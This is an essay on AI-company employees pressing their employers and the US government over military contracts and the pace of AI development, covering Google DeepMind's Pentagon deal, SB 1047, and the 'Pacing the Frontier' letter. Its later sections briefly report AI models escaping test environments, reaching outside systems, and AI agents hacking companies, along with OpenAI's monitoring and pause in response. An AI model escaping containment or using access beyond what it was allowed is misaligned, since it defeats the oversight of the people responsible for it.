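Alex Turner of Google DeepMind acted more like a moderate partner than anyone at OpenAI did. He had a detailed proposal and direct access to senior people, and he says he never spoke to journalists during the campaign, even off the record. He described the campaign after leaving, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

Turner began in January with a different aim. Department of Homeland Security officers had shot and killed two people, and he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. Turner reasoned that it wouldn't care about a hundred research engineers quitting but might care about a few people it could not replace, and he settled on Dean. Dean, Google's thirtieth employee, helped to lead the Gemini project and had signed a pledge in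 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

Relying on one person was deliberate. Turner thought Google could break up a group of senior employees by offering some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, which would make the others doubt that leaving would achieve anything.

#### The petition and the brief

In February, Dean suggested that Turner email Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. None of them replied, so Turner asked Dean to lunch, and Dean agreed.

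On 26 February, a day before Anthropic's deadline, Turner wrote in a DeepMind discussion channel that the industry should stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He understood that Google frowned on organising in large channels, so he contacted them privately about a petition to Dean. It asked for Anthropic's red lines to apply at Google too, and he says about 250 people signed within a day or two. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, put the figure at more than 100, perhaps from an earlier count. Turner wanted Dean to know that staff would support him if he fought the deal.

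He later regretted that the petition asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans. He had chosen that limit to match Anthropic's position, and concluded that he had given up part of what he wanted before any negotiation began.

Dean signed the court brief on 9 March after Turner approached him. This was Turner's clearest success, because an executive had publicly departed from Google's silence. Turner says he was also responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from DeepMind. He urged Google's lawyers to file a separate brief for the company, but Google did not, although Microsoft did.

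#### Twenty-five pages

Turner expected that if Dean threatened to leave, Pichai would ask what it would take to keep him. A vague answer would get a vague promise, so on his holidays Turner wrote a 25-page framework that Dean could hand over. Under it:

- Google would refuse to supply AI for targeting without human control or for untargeted profiling of people, but could still support uses such as missile defence.
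- The chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on contracts. The cloud division, which sells to the military, would get two of its seven seats, and the body could delay a deal for no more than ten days.
- The review body would give its advice in private. If Google overrode it, the company would have to disclose this in a yearly report to its AI employees.
- Google could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

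Turner also included less important terms he was prepared to trade away, such as a right for the review body to appeal to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He says experts on military and surveillance law praised the draft. The notice rule addressed the weakness that had let Google drop its 2018 pledges without warning.

On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean in California and proposed that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has not disclosed the rest of the conversation. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" deal, and he sent them a memo explaining why he thought it would.

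On 1 April he wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. They referred him to their subordinates, who seemed excited but said he wouldn't hear back for months. He went back to the senior pair, warned them that the Pentagon wanted every contractor to accept its terms by early July, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. He says neither replied. Late one evening that month he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

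#### What rests on his word

Others have confirmed parts of this account. The petition reached the *New York Times*, Dean's name is on the court brief, and Turner has published a generic version of the framework. But Turner is the only source for the meeting with Dean, the managers' assurances, Hassabis's referral and the silence that followed. He acknowledges that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason he doesn't know about. He also knew of one senior person working hard to stop the deal, so others may have tried and left no trace.

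Turner's evidence doesn't establish his guess that Dean never threatened to leave. He argues that such a threat would have produced at least some binding terms. It might have, but Pichai could also have decided that angering the government would hurt Google more than losing Dean. Dean left in August, more than three months after the deal and too late to change its terms, and no public evidence ties his departure to the contract.

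### Why a moderate proposal got nowhere

Turner met most of the theory's requirements for a moderate partner, but he had no threat that he could end. He offered Google expertise, but nobody was boycotting Gemini in March because the public was angry at OpenAI. Avoiding journalists made him acceptable to executives, but it also kept his campaign from adding any pressure and made him easy to ignore.

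Google also could not grant Turner's request by itself. He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework, so Google would have had to give up the contract to adopt it. Moderates usually ask for concessions that are easier to make than those radicals demand, but his careful terms would have lost Google the contract just as a flat refusal would have, with the same risk of ending up like Anthropic.

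In April more than 560 other employees, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reject all classified work, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They argued that because classified networks are cut off from the internet, staff would never know if the military used Gemini for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Turner thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, but signed because he preferred it to no line at all. The number of signatures passed 600 around the time of the deal and kept rising. The letter came only days before Google signed, when Turner's proposal had already been with the policy staff for weeks, so it had little time to make his framework look reasonable by comparison.

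### What Google agreed to

The press reported Google's deal on 27 April. Under the contract, Google's AI is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise, and it "should not be used for" either. Lawyers told Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. It ranks as a statement, level one on the concession scale. Bullock added that Google has to adjust Gemini's safeguards if they block something lawful that the government wants to do, whereas OpenAI says it keeps control of its own. He also cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract than was known of Google's, so the part he had not seen could contain similar terms.

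Google never announced the deal internally. In a memo to staff, which Nolan quotes, it said it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to. It could also argue that refusing might bring legal and business risks, and Anthropic's experience made that argument hard to dispute.

Managers also reassured employees that the military would access Gemini only through an interface, as ordinary customers do. Turner suspects that the interface runs on isolated servers inside a military network, where Google cannot see the requests. This is a guess about a secret system, but it fits the reason the April signatories gave for refusing classified work.

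Google stopped bidding for a Pentagon drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. Turner credits the company for this but thinks such reviews can't do much under an "any lawful use" contract, because nobody at Google will learn of an objectionable use in time to review it.

#### The people who left

Turner's last day was 9 June, and he did not take a job at another AI company. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, resigned over the military contracts a few days later.

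Sofia Liguori, the researcher who later publicised DeepMind's lifelong ban on disparaging the company, resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she also objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel, and that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the Pentagon deal became public. In her farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human".

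These resignations came over more than four months, all after Google had signed, and none visibly changed the contract. Kalinowski also left OpenAI too late to affect the deal she objected to.

### When signatures worry the customer

Google's employees did influence the Pentagon. On 18 March the *New York Times* reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven after staff protests in 2018. A former official said they were more concerned because Google employees had joined the court brief. Some in the administration feared that Google would agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

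Turner takes some of the credit because he had recruited Dean and several other signatories. The customer's nervousness helps employees who want no deal, and it may have given them a few more weeks.

But Google's executives still wanted the contract. The Pentagon doubted Google's reliability, and the obvious way to reassure it was to give up any say over how the military used Gemini. The protests may therefore have contributed to the loose terms that the protesters disliked, though no public document shows this, and the Pentagon was demanding "any lawful use" from everyone anyway. The episode also gave Google a reason to keep its staff uninformed, because another public revolt would have confirmed the officials' doubts.

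OpenAI was less exposed to this problem. Some of its researchers signed the same brief, but the company already had its agreement by then, and it had never abandoned a Pentagon project because of its staff.

### Two cases, many differences

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Announced the deal itself, hours after the government punished Anthropic | Journalists revealed the deal two months later |
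| Customer pressure | Boycott of ChatGPT, with Claude at the top of the App Store | No comparable boycott |
| Chief executive's prior promises | Altman had told staff a day earlier that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines | No comparable public promise from Pichai in 2026, and the 2018 pledges were gone |
| Internal disclosure | Altman wrote to staff before and after the deal | No announcement to staff |
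| Signatures on the joint letter in its first days | More than 50 | Almost 400 |
| Binding terms | A ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, if OpenAI and the Pentagon signed it | None known |

The two companies differ in every row of the table, and any of the differences except the signatures could explain why only OpenAI amended its contract. Customer pressure looks like the strongest explanation. Someone who is annoyed with OpenAI can switch chatbots in a minute, while Google's customers may use Gemini inside products they have relied on for years. Altman's promise seems the next most important, since without it critics could have called the deal unwise but not hypocritical. Two cases can't show how much each factor contributed, or whether either would have been enough on its own.

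The Pentagon's position had also changed. On 2 March it had just expelled the supplier of the only advanced model in its most sensitive systems, and losing OpenAI as well would have been hard. By late April it had agreements with OpenAI and xAI, so it could be firmer with Google. Google might have won the same amendment in early March without any protest, and even a boycott might not have won it in April.

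The two cases are also not independent. Google's executives had watched OpenAI rush out a deal on a Friday and admit the following Monday that hurrying had been a mistake. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that, after the reaction against OpenAI, Google seemed to be hoping people had moved on. If Google kept quiet because of what happened to OpenAI, then the pressure that won a concession from OpenAI helped Google avoid making one.

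Other companies' terms would help show whether protest led to OpenAI's surveillance clause. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google. Warren asked whether all eight had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them wording that it had refused to Anthropic. If companies that faced no protest got the clause too, neither customers nor employees deserve much credit for it. A Pentagon official told Mills in March that the added language proved the dispute with Anthropic had never been about mass surveillance, which suggests the Pentagon gave up very little by agreeing to it.

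## What happens when employees appeal to the government instead of their employer?

In February 2026 Anthropic divided its list of things it will never allow into two categories. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), the first covers what the company refuses to do regardless of its competitors, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't give up alone. An employee who wants the company to give up something in the second category can persuade all her managers and still not succeed.

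Google and OpenAI staff asked both companies to stand with Anthropic against the Pentagon, but a day later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Some employees have instead taken their demands to the government, which can bind all the companies at once.

### Why a willing company says no

Suppose companies A and B can each race ahead or slow down. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

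| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Companies A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the leading AI companies. A would lose 2 by slowing down alone, so by the bargaining rule its employees would need a serious threat to win that concession. But A would gain 1 from a government rule that binds both companies, so its executives may well sign the employees' petition for one.

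Such a rule needs enforcement. Once B has slowed down, A can still gain 1 by cheating, so A's expected penalty must be more than 1. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine must be more than 2. Someone therefore needs a way to detect secret training runs and the authority to punish them, and a competitor in a country that hasn't joined can undermine the rule.

This assumes that the executives would prefer a joint slowdown. A company that expects to win the race, or doubts the danger, would put its payoff from slowing together below 2 and lobby against the rule. Several companies lobbied against the first such rule their employees supported.

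### The staff who backed SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, created a state board to oversee them, and protected whistleblowers. The Markup (2024) reported that Google warned lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and that Meta said it would deter innovation. OpenAI also opposed it. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic obtained amendments under which a company would face punishment only if its model harmed the public, then declined to explicitly support or oppose the amended bill. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

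The legislature passed the bill anyway. On 9 September 2024, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports their argument that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons or help them attack critical infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and take reasonable precautions.

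The point about feasibility was the most useful one that current and former employees could make. Newsom also heard about the dangers from academics, but the companies complained that the bill demanded too much, and the people who would have to do the testing were well placed to answer that complaint. Those who still worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta were also publicly contradicting their employers' lobbyists.

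Not everyone on the list took that risk. Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, agreed with the company's owner. Jan Leike had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Others had written separately to Newsom and the legislature's leaders on 23 August, in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024).

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it applied to models based on their cost and the computing power used to build them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that large models would face strict standards even for their most basic uses. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

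The governor accepted the signatories' main claim but still turned them down. He objected to the design of the bill, on which an AI engineer has no special authority. He began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Those companies could hint that they might build elsewhere, while the 120 employees who signed had nothing to threaten him with. Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco had also come out against the bill.

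The campaign had more success after the veto. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, claimed in a California State Senate press release that it had forced the big AI companies to be specific about the protections they could offer. Newsom convened a working group whose report led to SB 53. A year later, in a letter published by the advocacy group Encode (2025), a coalition reminded him of SB 53's origins, and he signed the bill. The 120 signatories probably deserve a little of the credit, but Wiener's coalition also included Hollywood figures, women's groups and youth activists.

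### Pacing the Frontier

The next appeal came from nearly ten times as many people. On 28 July 2026 employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatures by that evening. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 on 2 August.

OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier, but the signatories were more concerned with what might come next. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. They warned that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society might need more time, they wrote, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to make everyone slow down together.

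They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. In the example of companies A and B, these tools are the inspectors and the fines.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. They named no law, agency or deadline, and did not say how to tell when it was time to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later. The US government could satisfy the request as written with a modest research programme.

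That vagueness let people with very different views sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI added a personal comment that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Vie McCoy also signed but said she was not in favour of stopping. The launch-day list includes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later and suggested a temporary ban, and Sofia Liguori, who later left Google DeepMind over its military contracts.

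#### How it came together

The organisers are harder to identify than the signatories. They collected names on a public website that stayed open after the launch, where people could sign anonymously or add a comment in a personal capacity. The OpenAI employee "roon" joked that he had signed with his real name but the organisers thought his pseudonym was cooler. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, since the best-known researchers signed at a much higher rate than staff in general.

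At least one employer was involved before the petition was published. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language, and that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials.

### When the chief executive signs the petition

The best-known signatories ran the companies or their research. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, as did his counterpart at Meta, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

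akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the launch-day list, counts signatures by employer. The shares below come from figures that Andrew Trask posted that evening, using LinkedIn's count of each company's employees, so they are approximate.

| Company | Signatures at launch | Share of employees | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter |
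| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | No immediate reply to CNN |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated | Declined to comment |

About three-quarters of the signatures came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that endorsed the letter. Their endorsements in July were not concessions, because both companies held the letter's position before their staff signed it. On 4 June Anthropic had called for a worldwide mechanism to pause the most advanced AI development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Four days later OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development "if necessary", and it had been calling since 2023 for something like the international nuclear watchdog.

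The 253 signatories at Google and Meta look more like activists, since their employers had not publicly joined them. Even for them, signing seems to have carried little risk. Less than a quarter of all launch-day signatories were anonymous, compared with about half of those who signed the letter about the Pentagon's demands in February.

People who distrust the AI companies see their calls for a slowdown as an old lobbying tactic. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry, told AFP in June that talk of slowing down sounded like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm the public before both companies sold shares. Neither man was talking about the employees, but a company that wants rules for its rivals benefits when hundreds of its researchers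 ask for them.

The suspicion doesn't mean the signatories are insincere. Amodei cannot order Google to slow down any more than a junior engineer can, so he too has to petition the government for that. But he has authority over Anthropic's own pace, and the letter committed him to nothing there. If the same staff had asked Anthropic to adopt a limit, he would have been deciding company policy by signing.

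In return, the executives brought attention and access. Stan (2026) wrote in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that "the names are the story". A letter from a thousand unknown engineers probably would not have led to Altman being asked the same question on Capitol Hill. Polaroid chose the employees it would listen to and sent them to South Africa. OpenAI and Anthropic did not need to choose anyone, because their own leaders had joined the petitioners, and OpenAI's leaders had helped with the wording.

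### The answers from outside

Campaigners who wanted more were divided. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found it striking that such bitter rivals agreed, and called it a warning that people should heed. Mowshowitz recounts that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, went through the text clause by clause. Soares called it progress but objected to the opening phrase about realising AI's potential, which he thought was like treating a dangerous explosive as a good thing that needed a little extra care. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

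Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's version but defended the published one because the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. Every moderate petition gives up some force to gain signatures, but these signatories were trying less to pressure officials than to convince them that worry about AI was respectable. A bolder text with 200 names might have done that less well.

Readers who replied to Mowshowitz disagreed about whether staff letters can influence a government. One, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that officials know they can't judge these questions, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Another thought that staff letters succeed when they put pressure on the company's own management, as the letter to bring back Altman did. He doubted that an administration reluctant to give international bodies any control would listen, and compared the signatories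 to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons but had little say over them. He has a point about bargaining power, since staff who walk out cost their employer money, while a president loses very little if some OpenAI researchers resign.

The administration had already shown that it could slow companies down. In the two months before the letter, Nolan reports, it had suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks under export controls and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. It acted under few published rules. The signatories cited the government's monitoring of new models as something to build on, which Mowshowitz took as a pitch to the White House. Suspensions and delays can hold back a finished product, but the signatories wanted to pace the research that comes before it.

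If Washington does build the tools, it will be hard to attribute that to the employees, because Altman was making the same case in private and the models' behaviour was alarming officials on its own.

On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They urged AI companies to agree on a framework for pacing themselves. The employees had gone to the government because their companies could not slow down without each other, so the lawmakers' response returned the problem to the companies.

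John Schulman, a signatory who was by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had written that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting. Geoff Penington of OpenAI noted that competitors who agree to limit their output can break antitrust law. A government could remove that obstacle much more quickly than it could negotiate a treaty, and officials could have granted or refused a request for antitrust clearance more easily than a request to support an effort.

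### What OpenAI paused in August

Three weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down unilaterally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

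Along with the pause, OpenAI required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code and began monitoring many more training runs. It said the monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being watched. If the safety, security and research teams could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, the company expected them to stop the run.

The pause looks like a response to the employees, judging by its timing and vocabulary. The title of OpenAI's announcement used their word, "pacing". Pachocki, who had signed the letter, briefed reporters beforehand and said it was important to start building tools for coordinating this across companies and countries (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

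The order of events points elsewhere:

- Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.
- By 30 July Altman had said that the incident forced the company to pause training.
- On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra might have "critical" cyber abilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this to internal evaluations and expert assessments.
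- On 18 August it announced the two-week pause.

The restrictions therefore began before anyone published the letter. OpenAI's own rules also required some of what followed. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's Preparedness Framework, first written in 2023, committed it to hold back development of a model that reached the critical level until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI cited the incident and Astra as its two reasons and did not mention pressure from staff. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which is hard to reconcile with restrictions that started right after the attack.

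Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, as saying that OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem "was apparently more long-term and widespread than they initially thought". Andrew Freedman of Fathom claimed that more researchers would have left without a pause. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither man identified a demand that employees had put to management or a deadline they had set.

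Anthropic's staff signed the letter at three times the rate of OpenAI's, and its models had also got into outside systems during tests. Yet four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic usually presents itself as the more cautious company. If worried employees had been the main cause, Anthropic would have been more likely to stop than OpenAI. The companies' incidents differed, because OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment while Anthropic's had received internet access by mistake. OpenAI also had Astra, a model that might have crossed a line in the company's own rules, and Anthropic had no comparable model.

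Employees did affect the pause through their ordinary jobs. They tested Astra and reported that the result was too close to call, and executives accepted this when a more convenient reading would have kept the model on schedule. The letter could plausibly have made it more awkward to overrule the testers, because OpenAI's chief scientist and hundreds of its staff had publicly said they feared a loss of control. But nobody has produced evidence of this effect, and the framework and the incident explain the decision well enough without it.

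The framework had the same weakness as Google's AI Principles, and OpenAI was already rewriting it by the time of the pause. The company said most of the document was written when the dangers were theoretical, which was a good reason to revise it.

OpenAI had also shown that a company can withstand slowing down alone for two weeks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean companies giving themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, either by choice or because they have to. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about a delay of months or years, in which a rival could overtake whoever stopped first.

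## Can insiders stand in for outside groups that have no access?

Most people with a stake in what an AI company does will never meet its executives. The Palestinians whose phone calls an Israeli army unit kept on Microsoft's servers had nobody at Microsoft to complain to, and whoever chalked criticism on the pavement outside OpenAI in March 2026 had no meeting with Sam Altman. Employees can sometimes get such a meeting. To act for outsiders as a moderate partner, they would have to reach the executives who decide, be acceptable to them, bring a specific demand, speak for someone, offer something in return, and check that the company keeps its promise.

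### How employees fare

Employees are good at getting company leaders to hear them out. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind had lunch with Google's chief scientist and got a reply from Demis Hassabis. In May 2026, OpenAI staff got a meeting with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about a political group that the company's president was funding, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Belfield treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs and have a recognised claim to be heard on their subject. Nuclear scientists and strategists played this role in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Such experts are most persuasive before the terms of the debate are set. By the time Turner's proposal reached Hassabis in April 2026, the Pentagon was already demanding "any lawful use" from every supplier.

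Companies also accept employees more readily than protesters. Grandy and Hiatt (2023), in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, argue that radicals make poor negotiating partners because they are disruptive and usually ask for more than the other side can give. When the Rainforest Action Network used protests and a boycott against Staples, the company chose to work with the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund. Employees start out closer to management than any environmental group does, but their employer can quickly end that access by firing them, as Microsoft did with the employees who occupied its president's office. Staples could have stopped talking to the Environmental Defense Fund, but it had no power to fire the fund's staff.

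Insiders can write a demand that a company could carry out. Turner's framework specified who would sit on a review body and how many days it could hold up a contract, which few outsiders would know enough to propose. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked Washington only to support "tools" for pacing AI research, and journalists interpreted this differently. Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026) described a request for rules, while ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) carried a CNN story about a request to slow down. With a demand this loose, officials can grant the weakest version while the public believes that staff asked for much more.

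It is less clear whom employees speak for. The 747 people who signed the letter to restore Altman could fairly claim to speak for OpenAI's staff, but no outsider elected them. An insider who represents people she has never met can also give away what matters most to them. Turner's first petition asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans, and the foreigners he left out had no chance to object. Staff may not share their own company's politics either. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) used political donations to show that OpenAI's workers had split from their leadership and sided with the company's main competitor.

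Employees can check some promises because they may see contracts, budgets and test results that campaigners never will, but confidentiality agreements limit what they can disclose. They see nothing on a classified network, as the Google staff who opposed all classified work pointed out. Employees who find a broken promise will often have to report it to the managers who broke it.

### What can employees offer in return?

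A company makes concessions to moderates mainly to reduce conflict, and employees can promise this only when they are the ones causing it. The OpenAI employees' letter to restore Altman worked so well partly because the people making the threat could also drop it. An engineer who negotiates while outsiders picket the building can't promise that they will leave, because they did not choose her and have no reason to listen to her.

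The rule for bargaining power can show how much this matters. It counts all outside pressure, *C*, as a cost of refusing, which assumes that the pressure ends when the company yields. Suppose instead that a deal with employees ends only a share of it, *s*. The company will suffer the rest whatever it does, so it yields only when

Σ(*p* × *L*) + *s* × *C* > *P* + *q* × *G*

In the earlier worked example, the company yielded because refusing would cost $324 million, including $200 million in lost customers, while yielding would cost $290 million. If only half of those customers came back after the concession, the company would lose $100 million either way. Refusing would then add only $224 million in costs, so the company would refuse. It yields only if *s*, the share of the boycott that ends after the concession, is above 0.83. Customers who wanted the company to cancel its contract might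 well stay away if it only amended a clause.

Employees cannot promise an executive that *s* will be that high. They can offer their continued work, which is the first term in the rule, and legitimacy, meaning that the company can tell customers and recruits that its own experts are satisfied.

AI companies benefit from being seen as legitimate because researchers care where they work. Fortune (2024) suggested that growing distrust of Altman, fed by revelations from the former director Helen Toner, might be helping Anthropic to recruit. Jan Leike had just moved there from OpenAI for a nearly identical job. A satisfied safety researcher therefore helps the company keep and attract others. Her approval probably does much less to calm protesters, because they know the company pays her.

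A company can end its negotiation with an employee by telling her to stop. An outside group could ignore the instruction and publicise it, but an employee who ignores it gives her employer grounds to dismiss her. Executives therefore decide how long the negotiation lasts, and they can wait until the picketers have left.

Chenoweth and Schock describe research on the Texas women's movement in which moderates publicly separated themselves from radicals, won a hearing from politicians and got closer to their goals. An employee who condemned an office occupation could likewise become more acceptable to management, but she would have even less influence over the occupiers.

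### Do radicals make employees look reasonable?

Employees might benefit from protesters they cannot control by looking sensible beside them. The best experimental evidence is in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 Americans in total, one about animal rights and one about climate.

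Each participant first read about one activist group. The researchers varied whether its agenda and its tactics were moderate or radical, which made four versions. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with animal blood. In the climate experiment, activists damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

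| | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,116 | 1,656 |
| Scale | 7 points | 100 points |
| Support for the moderate group after reading about radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.2 |
| Support for the moderate group after reading about moderate tactics | 5.01 | 69.3 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both experiments, but only by about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. Participants also saw the moderates as less extreme and identified with them more. In the climate experiment, they were a little more willing to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event. Support for the radicals fell when they used radical tactics, but support for the wider cause did not.

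In the experiments, only tactics had a consistent effect. A group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year did almost nothing to help the moderates when it marched peacefully. If executives react as the participants did, employees gain little from outsiders who only ask for more. At Google in April 2026, more than 560 employees asked the company to refuse all classified work while Turner was proposing limits on it. Both used letters and persuasion, so the experiments give little reason to think that the larger demand made Turner's proposal look moderate.

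The effect is probably smaller outside the experiments. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easier to notice, as Simpson, Willer and Feinberg acknowledge. Over weeks of news coverage, people might blend the groups together. The participants were also paid online volunteers giving their opinions of fictional groups, with no money or reputation at stake.

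Later studies have mixed results. *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments with invented newspaper articles. In one, with 485 participants, a violent faction in a protest about a British university's catering raised support for the moderates. In the other, with 455 participants, a similar faction in an American campaign against fracking only lowered support for the radicals. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports surveys of the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. Support for more moderate climate organisations rose, but there were signs of polarisation. This study looked at a real protest, though other news that week could have affected the answers.

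All of these researchers measured public opinion. An executive deciding on a contract has different concerns. In the bidding experiment, offers rose with the threatened harm. Public sympathy would help a moderate employee only if customers or lawmakers acted on it.

### Moderates or radicals?

Whether protesting employees count as moderates depends on whom they are compared with. The Google employees who signed the Maven letter were moderate compared with campaigners who wanted Google broken up, but radical compared with Jeff Dean, who was comfortable with Google selling Gmail to the military. Management at Polaroid and Microsoft treated activist employees as the radicals and dealt with someone else instead.

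Some employees want to be the radical flank. Reis cites a 2025 guide to resistance by Mohamed Abdalla, who argues that technology workers need a radical flank. Sum and colleagues interviewed one organiser who favoured "militant unionism", accepting greater risk for the chance of greater wins, and another who saw a possible model for resisting AI in the Luddites, who smashed factory machines during the Industrial Revolution.

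Militant employees are a plausible source of pressure because they can withhold work the company needs. But management will probably not accept them as negotiating partners afterwards, so someone else has to be ready with a proposal. Nobody seems to have been ready at Microsoft in 2025. *Waves of Contention* finds no benefit from a radical flank before or at the height of a protest wave if the state is cracking down heavily. Where there is no crackdown, moderates gain by distancing themselves from radicals after the peak, or once they have won concessions. If the same is true of employees, colleagues who negotiate should not expect to benefit from militants while the company is firing people.

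### Objections to employees as representatives

#### Their pay ties them to the company

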